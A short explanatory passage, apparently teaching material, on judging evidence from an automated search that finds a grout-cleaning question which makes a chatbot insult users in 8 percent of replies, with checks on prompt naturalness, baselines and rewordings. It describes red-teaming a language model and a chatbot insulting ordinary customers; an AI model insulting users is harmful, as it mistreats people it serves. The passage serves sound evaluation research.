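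Suppose a search finds a question about grout that a chatbot answers with an insult in 8 percent of responses. The researchers report that they limited the question's mean cross-entropy to 6 before the search, and that raising the limit to 9 increased the rate only to 10 percent. Among 10,000 recorded questions about cleaning, the highest rate was 2 percent. People who had not seen the scores judged that a customer might ask the question, and 40 of 300 rewordings also produced insults. These results are good evidence that the chatbot sometimes insults people who ask ordinary questions. To forecast how many people it will insult, the researchers would still need to know how often customers ask about grout and how often each wording produces an insult.
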